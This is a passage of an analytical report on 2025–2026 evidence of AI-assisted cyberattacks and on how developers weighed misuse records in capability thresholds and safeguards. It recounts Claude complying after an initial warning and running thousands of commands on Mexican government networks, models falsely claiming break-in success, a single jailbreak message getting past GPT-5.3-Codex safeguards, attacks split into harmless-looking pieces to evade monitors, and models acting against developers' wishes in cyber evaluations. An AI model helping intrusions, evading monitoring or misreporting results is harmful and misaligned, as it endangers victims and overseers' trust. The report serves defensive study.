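Unmitigated Risk argued that these signs of AI "used to be tells" and are now camouflage. Anyone who relies on them to find malware will start to miss some of it. Ordinary programmers are also using AI for more of their work, so harmless software will have the same tidy notes and long explanations, and these will no longer make a file suspicious.

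Analysts are also likely to overestimate AI's offensive capability when they find traces of it in malware. If most programmers use AI, most malware authors probably do too, and a trace of AI in their code will be almost no evidence of capability. To assess capability, analysts would need to know which parts the model contributed and how hard those parts were, which they can seldom learn from the comments in a script.

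Careless hackers are also more likely to leave traces of AI. A hacker can delete the notes and the invented score in a minute, or tell the model to leave them out. Google spotted AI in the zero-day exploit because the hackers did neither. Hultquist's remark to SiliconANGLE that there are "probably many more" such exploits is therefore reasonable, but nobody can estimate the number from the one that was easy to recognise.

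### Google's reports after May 2026

The later reports contain more direct evidence because Google started to find the attackers' scaffolding, such as instruction files for AI agents. An instruction file is much better evidence of AI use than a writing style, since its only purpose is to direct an agent.

Google published its next report on 8 September 2026. Its main case was a second-quarter intrusion by a criminal who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details from other organisations, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The AI agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses by themselves.

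CyberInsider reported that Google's analysts thought the case was important for its speed and independence but did not consider the technique new. As with the three-hour break-in in Anthropic's ShinyHunters case, there is no figure for how long the same work would take without AI, and the six hours may not include the time spent writing the prepared instructions.

Google also found an exposed server with a platform called Recon, which held files of instructions and notes for agents. A later, more finished version could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as keys for cloud and AI services. This shows that AI agents were part of a working criminal operation. The number of secrets is a weaker sign of the agents' ability, because obtaining secrets takes much more skill than sorting them.

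According to CyberInsider's account of the September report, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous process to both discover zero-days and exploit them against real targets. A Chinese espionage group had tried to design an agent that observed a target and decided what to do next, but it had not got beyond building the framework.

Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google reported the discovery of exploit_agent, an AI-driven hacking system on an exposed server. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how several agents, using both leading commercial models and models on the operator's own machines, continuously compared widely used web software before and after its makers released a fix, since the change shows roughly where the flaw was. The system then drafted an exploit and ran it against computers that did not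 yet have the fix.

Google's evidence that the operator spoke Russian was in the code. One comment, in Russian, was an instruction to whoever set up the system to enter the access keys there and "not in the chat". Victim data on the server suggested an interest in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state.

Google said attackers had automated discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". "Discovery" here means identifying a flaw that someone else had already found and patched, which is easier than finding an unknown one. If CyberInsider described the September limit correctly, exploit_agent does not cross it, because the limit concerned zero-days. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, described the limit more broadly, saying Google had not yet seen any fully autonomous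 attack process used on real targets. On that version, the November report overturned the September one.

Google may also have had trouble establishing how the victims' data got onto the server. The same machine held scripts for guessing passwords, planting hidden access points on websites and removing other hackers' access points, and the operator could have used these by hand. Stolen data on the same server as an automatic system is good evidence that the operator had broken into something. To show that the system did it alone, investigators would need records that connect a particular break-in with an exploit the agents wrote and ran. Neither Otto nor Riley mentioned such records, though Google may have them.

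Even on a cautious reading, the operator of exploit_agent relied on a model for much more than the malware of 2025 did. PROMPTSTEAL had a model write a few routine commands, whereas the operator of exploit_agent had one understand a flaw and build the attack. It is also technically plausible that a model could do this work in November 2026. Riley reported that security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in print management software within a day of the flaws' disclosure.

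Not all AI-written exploits work. After the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them, according to Otto. This is a new form of the easy-detection argument of 2025, but it is less reassuring now. People who publish exploits to get attention don't need them to work, but an automatic system that tests its exploits on real websites soon identifies the ones that do.

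Google itself said that such systems leave many traces and are therefore easier to detect for now. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. An organisation that installs fixes within hours would avoid most of what exploit_agent can do, but few can do that for every program they run.

Google also published numbers that could indicate a wider effect. Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws.

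The August figure is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were still 11 a month and the flaws came to light independently, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 400 months. But the flaws don't come to light independently, because one group may use several in a single campaign, as criminals did in August with the two flaws in the print management software. Defenders also use AI to look for attacks, so they may be noticing zero-days that they would have missed in 2025. The count includes every exploited zero-day, whether or not AI was involved, so it can show that attackers are finding or using more of them but not how many are due to AI.

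## What victims and outside investigators found

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that build the models attackers use. During 2026, Amazon and several security firms and governments published accounts of AI-assisted break-ins. They started from files on attackers' servers or from victims' networks instead of a developer's logs, so their accounts are a useful check on the developers' reports.

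### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the best outside account of an attacker with little skill. Amazon's analysts came across a server the attacker was using and had left open to anyone. It held AI-written attack plans, notes in Russian, source code and files stolen from victims.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard a network's connection to the internet, in more than 55 countries. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the product. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages reachable from the internet, protected only by weak passwords. Some organisations had several of the devices, so there were fewer victims than firewalls, but Amazon did not say how many. At several organisations, the attacker went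 on to steal the complete database of staff credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting data, but Amazon did not report any ransomware.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to plan attacks and write tools, and another for help when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker gave an AI service a full map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. Amazon wrote that the number and variety of tools would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers. However, the tools were crude and failed in unusual situations.

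The attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, attacks repeatedly failed because victims had installed the fixes, had closed the relevant connections or were running unaffected versions. The attacker judged one victim's main systems to be "well-protected". When an attack stalled, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

These notes are better evidence about skill than anything in Anthropic's ransomware case. The attacker in Amazon's case repeatedly failed at tasks a competent hacker could do, such as repairing an exploit that didn't work. The case therefore supports Anthropic's prediction that AI would let less experienced people run large campaigns, but it also shows that this campaign got stuck wherever the defences were decent.

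The figure of 600 compromised firewalls is weaker evidence of uplift. Hackers were guessing common passwords with free software long before chatbots existed. AI probably helped more after the attacker got in, with sorting hundreds of stolen configuration files and exploring unfamiliar networks. Amazon also didn't report how many firewalls the attacker tried. If it was 60,000, one in 100 had a weak password, and the result reflects the owners' password choices more than AI's contribution.

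The failures also don't show the limits of early 2026 models, because Amazon mostly describes a person who asked a model for a plan and then struggled when the network didn't match it. An agent that receives the error message itself can try something else instead.

Amazon has commercial interests here. It is a major investor in Anthropic, and its post recommends several of its own security products and does not name the AI services involved. But its main advice, to take login pages off the internet and require a second check at login, doesn't depend on buying anything from Amazon. Amazon also published two internet addresses that the attacker had used, but warned that such indicators had limited value because the attacker relied on tools that professional security testers also use.

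### Nine Mexican government bodies

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, reported the other well-documented case. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), Gambit found that one hacker had broken into at least nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, taken over hundreds of internal systems and stolen 195 million citizen records, or 150 gigabytes of data. Check Point, another security vendor, notes in *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* that researchers discovered this only after recovering material from servers the hacker controlled.

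Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the 195 million records can't each belong to a different resident. Some people probably have several records, and perhaps some records belong to people who have died. The two totals are consistent, since 150 gigabytes divided by 195 million records is under 800 bytes per record, about enough for a name, an identity number and an address.

According to Xcitium's *Claude Code Mexico Breach*, some of the named bodies denied being breached and said that checks of their systems and logs had found no unauthorised access. They may be right, or their logs may have been incomplete, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the agencies' records.

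The evidence about Claude is stronger, because Gambit had the hacker's side of the exchange. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* says the user told Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Check Point went further, writing that AI had handled the exploitation work and was the "operational core" of the attack. Expert Insights made the more modest claim that Gambit had found a mix of manual techniques and AI automation.

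The case also allows a rare comparison between a developer's statement and outside evidence. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in February that it had identified the hacker's attempts to use its models and that its tools had refused to comply. But the industrial security firm Dragos examined files from the same campaign for *AI in the Breach* and found that OpenAI's GPT models had processed the data the hacker collected and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. Both accounts could be true if the models refused to help with hacking but agreed to summarise stolen tables, since summarising tables looks like ordinary office work. Someone who had read only OpenAI's statement would still have concluded that its models contributed nothing.

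OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. OpenAI thanked Gambit for getting in touch, and Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims. Their statements leave it unclear whether either company understood the scale of the campaign before Gambit contacted them.

### The water company in Monterrey

Gambit had asked Dragos to look at one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos went through more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The largest was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote and named "APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules were all based on publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising its tools in response to failures, and one went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimated that Claude had cut this kind of work from days or weeks to hours.

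In January 2026 the hacker, who was already inside the utility's office network, asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial equipment and classified it as an important target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the hacker had reached the industrial systems.

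Dragos found no sign that the hacker had been looking for industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude supplied both the idea of targeting it and the knowledge. Claude did more than make the hacker more productive, because the hacker would probably not have targeted the server without it. This is only one case, though, and the attempt did not get past a password.

Dragos concluded that companies could no longer rely on prevention alone and also needed to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and in Monterrey prevention stopped the attack. But Dragos also played down the threat, which a company interested only in sales might not have done. It wrote that public discussion had sometimes amplified "fear and hype", and that it had not seen AI give attackers new abilities against industrial systems.

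That assessment dates from the spring. In September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that hackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet, in a campaign that had affected energy, water, food and chemical facilities, among others.

### What governments reported in the autumn

By then many attackers were using public packages such as PentAGI as their scaffolding. Government agencies call these packages "agentic offensive frameworks", and security testers use them legitimately. The developer of ARTEX, the best known package, stopped publishing its code on 8 October 2026, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

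CISA, the American agency that protects civilian government networks, has the most direct evidence because it helps victims respond. Its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. According to the alert, the frameworks let attackers target more organisations, faster and by more routes, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they target.

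CISA published no case details, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The article also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA and others, but it does not report that AI was involved in each of them. Response firms had told Reuters that they were seeing 30 to 100 percent more breaches than a year earlier, counting all breaches, whether or not AI was involved.

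Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). In its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency wrote that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also wrote that the tools contributed to "an uplift in capability", by which it seems to have meant that they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. The agency was in effect using "capability" to mean both what an attacker can do at all and how much an attacker can do in a week.

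According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), a Chinese group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, and in some cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to the target's cloud systems in under three hours. Greig reported this as something Canadian officials had dealt with themselves. But the centre credits Microsoft with the finding that Storm-0940 used ARTEX, so the three-hour figure probably comes from Microsoft as well.

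The centre's own evidence comes from servers it found running AI hacking tools around the world. About 46 percent ran ARTEX, 28 percent CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent PentAGI. The centre didn't publish the number of servers, and some may belong to legitimate testers. It also saw ARTEX servers targeting Canadian organisations for several months, but noted that this did not mean anyone had broken in.

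Soon afterwards Canada's government found unauthorised activity on its own networks and said that the hackers appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). Digital Journal's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney then confirmed that the attack had compromised data. Neither article explains how the investigators recognised the use of AI.

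Government agencies have a reason to emphasise AI even though they don't sell security products. They want organisations to install updates, and a warning about AI gets more attention than another reminder about passwords. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to blame AI for a data loss than a weak password, even when both were involved.

### How well the two pictures match

Outsiders largely agree with the developers about attackers' techniques. Amazon, Dragos, CISA and the British NCSC all describe familiar methods and known weaknesses, and Verizon found the same when it compared Anthropic's data with its own breach records. A possible exception is a second Amazon study, published in November and reported by Greig, on Chinese hackers who allegedly used a framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities. If Amazon is right, the case resembles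 GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws, except that this attack reached real victims.

They also agree that attackers have become faster and can reach more targets. The EU's cybersecurity agency thinks so too, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). But these organisations share information and cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. Neither they nor Anthropic published a comparison between the time an attack took with AI and the time the same group used to need.

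The Canadian centre wrote on 21 November that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", because people still chose the targets, set the objectives and supervised. Five days earlier, Google had announced a system that found and exploited flaws without human intervention. Both accounts can be right, since someone had to build that system and choose the kind of victim it would attack.

The evidence on well-defended targets is more mixed. Amazon's attacker failed against them, the Monterrey hacker failed to get past one password, and the British NCSC said that ordinary precautions would stop nearly everything. But when Switzerland's cybersecurity centre announced its first confirmed cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, every attack it knew of had succeeded, in some cases through standard passwords or known flaws. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached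 Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) later reported that four of five attacks had succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

The Swiss figure of four successes out of five depends on who reports, which could explain why it is so much higher than GTG-1002's handful out of about 30. Suppose agents attacked 1,000 Swiss organisations and broke into 40. If the centre heard about four of those 40 and one of the other 960, it would record a success rate of 80 percent when the true rate was 4 percent. Developers can avoid this bias because their logs include an agent's failed attacks as well as its successful ones.

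Governments also see attacks that developers can't. The British NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Developers have no logs of attackers using open models, and they log access through a reseller under somebody else's account. If these routes become more popular, developers could report fewer cases while the number of victims rises.

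### Victims' records and model logs

Victims and developers hold different halves of the evidence:

| Question | Developer's log | Victim's records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker ask the model to do? | Shows this in full, for that developer's models | Almost never show this |
| Did the model refuse, make mistakes or invent results? | Often shows this | Show only the attempts that reached the network |
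| Did the break-in work? | Shows the output of tools and the model's own claims | Show this, if the logs are complete |
| What did the attacker do by hand? | Usually leaves this out | Show the actions, but not who chose them |
| What happened afterwards? | Rarely shows this | Show the downtime, the ransom demand and the cost of repairs |
| Whom else did the attacker target? | Often shows this | Don't show this |

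The two records would be most valuable together. Suppose a log contains Claude's claim that it gained administrator access to a company's server at 2:14 in the morning. The claim is true if the server recorded an administrator login from the attacker's address then, and false if it recorded only rejected passwords. Anthropic often found false claims like this in the GTG-1002 case. Checking 50 such claims would give an error rate, one of the numbers that critics of Anthropic's report on the case wanted. Anthropic could have asked the organisations it notified for the matching server entries.

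Victims have trouble telling whether AI was involved, since a script can issue commands as fast as an agent. A trace of a particular framework is better evidence, and the Swiss centre shares technical indicators of these tools with operators of critical infrastructure. But a framework can usually work with several models, so investigators may not be able to tell from the trace which one chose the commands. CERT-UA had an easier case with PROMPTSTEAL because its code contained its requests to the model.

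An attacker's own server can fill some of these gaps. Amazon found the attacker's admissions of failure, which might never have appeared in a chat, and evidence that the attacker had used two AI services, whose providers would each have seen only part of the activity. Gambit found both the conversations and the stolen data. But investigators get this material only from hackers who carelessly leave a server exposed, and those hackers may be less skilled than others.

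## How the reports entered capability conclusions and policy

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge whether hackers could do serious harm with it. Developers have used records of misuse to choose what to test and to improve how they detect hackers. They rely on tests to decide how dangerous a model is, and have hardly used misuse records for that.

### Choosing what to test

Google DeepMind made an early and systematic attempt to connect the two kinds of evidence. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed a catalogue from Google's threat intelligence group, which held more than 12,000 instances of what they called "AI involvement in cyber incidents".

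The 12,000 instances were what Rodriguez and colleagues elsewhere in the paper call "AI use attempts", not attacks. Their examples include generating fake company profiles, asking about character encoding in a file-sharing program and researching a publicly known flaw. An instance was therefore probably a request to a chatbot, or a few related ones. Much of the data seems to be the Gemini activity of government-backed groups that Google had surveyed in January 2025.

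The researchers combined the catalogue with Mandiant's records of break-ins and a public database of major attacks. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers, since making an easy stage slightly easier changes little. They picked 50 practice challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. These came from the private library of a security company, Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

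Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones, with up to 30 commands allowed per challenge. It often made small mistakes in its commands or fell back on generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model "currently lacks the offensive cybersecurity capabilities to enable breakthrough capabilities" for attackers. The misuse records had influenced which tests they chose, but they based this conclusion on the test results.

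Some of their other conclusions go beyond the test results. They wrote that AI mainly improved attackers' "speed and scale", but they published only success rates, which don't show how much time a hacker would save. They also listed reconnaissance among the stages where models showed significant potential, although Gemini succeeded at only 11 percent of the reconnaissance tasks, compared with 40 percent of the tasks on avoiding detection. Both claims fit what Google had seen hackers do with Gemini better than they fit the test results.

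Choosing tests this way makes them more realistic, but it also ties them to what hackers have already tried. Most of the hackers in Google's records were asking a chatbot questions. An agent that attacks a network needs to keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes for hours, and chat records contain little evidence of that skill. A limit of 30 commands is also too low for an operation like GTG-1002's, which took place six months later.

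### The "inflection point"

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) drew on both test scores and misuse to claim that the world had reached "an inflection point for AI's impact on cybersecurity". It cited a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which teams used language models to find previously unknown flaws in software. It also cited GTG-2002's data extortion campaign and the hacker who had targeted Vietnamese telecommunications companies.

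The post also reported gains on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9 percent of them when allowed ten attempts at each, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent. When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 case in November, it said it had based the inflection point claim on "systematic evaluations showing cyber capabilities doubling in six months" and had also been tracking real attacks.

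A benchmark score can double without capability doubling. Anthropic used 37 Cybench challenges, so the improvement was from about 13 solved to about 28, and the score could not double again because it was already above 50 percent. Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9 percent with one attempt and a $2 limit. With 30 attempts, at a cost of about $45 per task, the same model scored 66.7 percent.

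Unlike the scores, the misuse cases show that criminals were using these abilities. But two cases are too few to show how quickly such attacks were becoming more common. Anthropic was careful on this point in October, writing that progress "could" become quite fast or that usage "could" grow quite quickly.

In November, Anthropic presented the GTG-1002 campaign as a sign of how quickly the change described in its October post had come. It had investigated the campaign in September, so it almost certainly knew about GTG-1002 when it published that post. The campaign is still evidence for the post's claim, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

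Because attackers were benefiting from AI, Anthropic assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing software flaws. It said it had deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware, but finding flaws is useful to both sides. With 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in more than a third of the CyberGym projects. The threat reports thus helped justify making a model more capable in cybersecurity, on the argument that defenders needed the help.

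### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model counts as "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences) or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI first applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, explains the decision. OpenAI had judged the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High.

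History did shape what OpenAI tested. Its staff analysed past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched a test to each skill:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
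| Professional capture the flag | Solve competition challenges | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out whole attacks on practice networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three evaluations. OpenAI warned that passing was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the practice networks had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack. A scenario also counted as solved even if the model succeeded in only one of 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the longer attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model qualified as High, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility".

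The public message was less cautious and presented a precaution as a finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune then reported that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm.

OpenAI based the rating on tests, not on misuse of its models. The system card lists threat intelligence among the safeguards, as a way to find malicious users after release. Twenty days later, OpenAI published a threat report that was mostly about scams and propaganda. Nothing in it suggested that OpenAI had just become much more worried about hacking.

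OpenAI's definitions explain part of the gap. The system card separates "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, from "frontier-level cyber operations", which are sustained campaigns with serious effects. Nearly all the hackers in OpenAI's threat reports were getting help with the conventional kind, so catching twice as many of them would probably not have changed the rating.

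Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign, published several months before OpenAI rated any of its own models High, comes close to OpenAI's description of that level. But people still played a large part in the campaign, and Anthropic did not say how well the breached organisations were defended, so readers cannot tell whether they were "reasonably hardened". Even a general description of the victims' defences would have made the case much more useful for judging thresholds.

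### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", requires much more. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

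OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives the details. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

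OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts later found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. These results are much stronger than anything in a threat report, partly because OpenAI's staff knew exactly what help the model had received.

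Irregular's tests gave slightly different results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The disagreement may be partly about what "hardened" means, since a system can be hardened without having every available protection switched on. The definition matters because OpenAI's threshold depends on it.

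Hackers' use of Astra could not have contributed to the rating because OpenAI had not yet released the model. The simplest reason misuse plays so little part in threshold decisions is that developers have to choose their safeguards before release, when the only misuse on record involves older models.

A developer also can't use a threat report to rule out a dangerous ability. A threshold concerns what a skilled attacker could do with the model, and threat reports can't set an upper limit on that. A report could only confirm that an ability exists, and by then the model would already be in use.

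Records of past misuse could still help developers check their tests. If a company's tests put a model below a threshold, and hackers then used it to do something the threshold was supposed to cover, the tests must have been too easy to fail or badly chosen. Developers need such checks because tests go out of date quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind February's High rating because they no longer separated one strong model from another, and had replaced them with harder ones. Its published reasoning about Astra doesn't compare any test results with what hackers had done with earlier models.

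### How Anthropic used incidents

Anthropic's documents follow a similar pattern. When it released Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its safety policy had no formal threshold for cyber capability, so threat reports could not be evidence for or against a model having crossed one. Anthropic later used evaluations to support its statement that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released".

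In the same document, however, Anthropic did respond to real events by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The disclosures concerned models that, without instruction from criminals, had done things their developers did not want during testing. Anthropic therefore treated its own models' accidents as evidence about risk, which it does not seem to have done with hackers' campaigns.

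That may be reasonable, because an accident during a test can show that a developer was wrong about how a model behaves, whereas a company that sells access to a capable model expects some customers to misuse it. The contents page of one of Anthropic's risk reports lists threat intelligence, monitoring and rewards for people who report weaknesses among the measures that reduce risk for models under the company's stricter "ASL-3" protections. OpenAI had also listed threat intelligence as a measure that reduces risk.

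### No misuse found on the strongest models

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This finding has several possible explanations, with very different implications.

For Mythos, limited access is probably the main one. Anthropic first offered a version called Mythos Preview to a consortium that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described as "dozens of entities", including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. By June about 200 organisations had access, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. Few of them are likely to have been hackers, though a criminal might have got in with an API key stolen from a consortium member. GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model all failed.

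Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, according to SOCRadar's *What Do You Need to Know About Claude Fable 5?* (2026). The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December to August, so Fable was available for at most 84 of about 274 days. Investigators also need time to find an operation and understand it.

By a rough calculation, the absence of cases proves little. Anthropic described at least five notable hacking operations over those nine months. If Fable had no special safeguards and had attracted such operations at the same rate as all the other models combined, Anthropic would have expected about 1.5 cases by the end of August, with about a 22 percent chance of finding none. At half that rate, the chance of finding none would have been about 46 percent.

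The safeguards make the statement harder to interpret. SC Media reported that Anthropic's systems block cybersecurity requests to Fable or reroute them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. If a hacker selected Fable and asked for help with a break-in, but Opus answered, Anthropic might reasonably record this as misuse of Opus. The absence of misuse on Fable would then be partly a result of the safeguards. It would still be good news, because the hacker would not have got the stronger model's help, but it would not show that hackers had not tried to use Fable.

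Anthropic may also have missed something. Attackers who divide their work into innocent-looking tasks are difficult to spot, and a request that the classifiers don't recognise as hacking would still go to Fable. Anthropic did report a single misuse of a Fable or Mythos model, for illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. At least one person misusing Claude could therefore reach the strongest models, though not for hacking in this case.

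Limited access for Mythos, and rerouting and a short period of availability for Fable, are enough to explain the result. Undetected misuse may also have occurred, but the statement gives no basis for estimating how much. Anthropic could make the statement more informative by publishing how many accounts set off Fable's cyber classifiers and how many of those it then banned. Anthropic's own tests show that the models are capable, so the statement is not evidence that they are weak.

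### Safeguards that changed after misuse

Misuse has had a more direct effect on detection. Anthropic built a classifier after the extortion campaign, and after GTG-1002 it wrote that it had "expanded our detection capabilities and developed better classifiers". It was also working on ways to detect large attacks spread across many accounts or sessions. In October 2025 it described summarising activity across a whole organisation, so that staff could see what many separate requests added up to. In September 2026 it said it had strengthened its safeguards after every case in the report.

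Anthropic gave few details, with good reason, since a precise description would help hackers avoid the new classifiers. But this means outsiders can't tell how well the changes worked. Anthropic could run each new classifier on records of earlier operations and publish the share it would have caught.

OpenAI tested the monitors that watch for misuse of Astra on difficult examples, including conversations supplied by its own investigators. This is probably the clearest use of misuse evidence in OpenAI's system cards. The evidence helped OpenAI judge whether its monitors would detect a hacker, but it played no part in assessing what Astra could help a hacker do.

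GTG-1002's method of splitting an attack into harmless pieces also matches a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged. In February 2026, OpenAI listed "mosaic decomposition" among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and called it "under-studied". The risk was that someone might break a campaign into small steps, none of which the monitors would flag as dangerous. By September, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more of their activity at once. It did not credit Anthropic's report for this and may have reached the idea independently.

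The figures from February show why detecting hackers remained difficult. On deliberately hard examples, OpenAI's main monitor flagged about 89 percent of the model's answers that it should have flagged, but only 24 percent of the answers it flagged were really a problem. In ordinary use, harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, so investigators may have to review many innocent programmers and security testers to find one criminal. OpenAI responded by asking people who often use the riskiest features to verify their identity. It would then have more information than the user's story, which avoids some of the difficulty Google had when a hacker claimed to be playing capture the flag.

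Jailbreaks make the investigators' work more important. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took about ten hours to find a single message that could get past GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. With up to 200 tries, the message worked on 78 percent of the forbidden requests tested. OpenAI decided that the remaining risk was acceptable partly because people who broke through would "still be subject to detection and enforcement". In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

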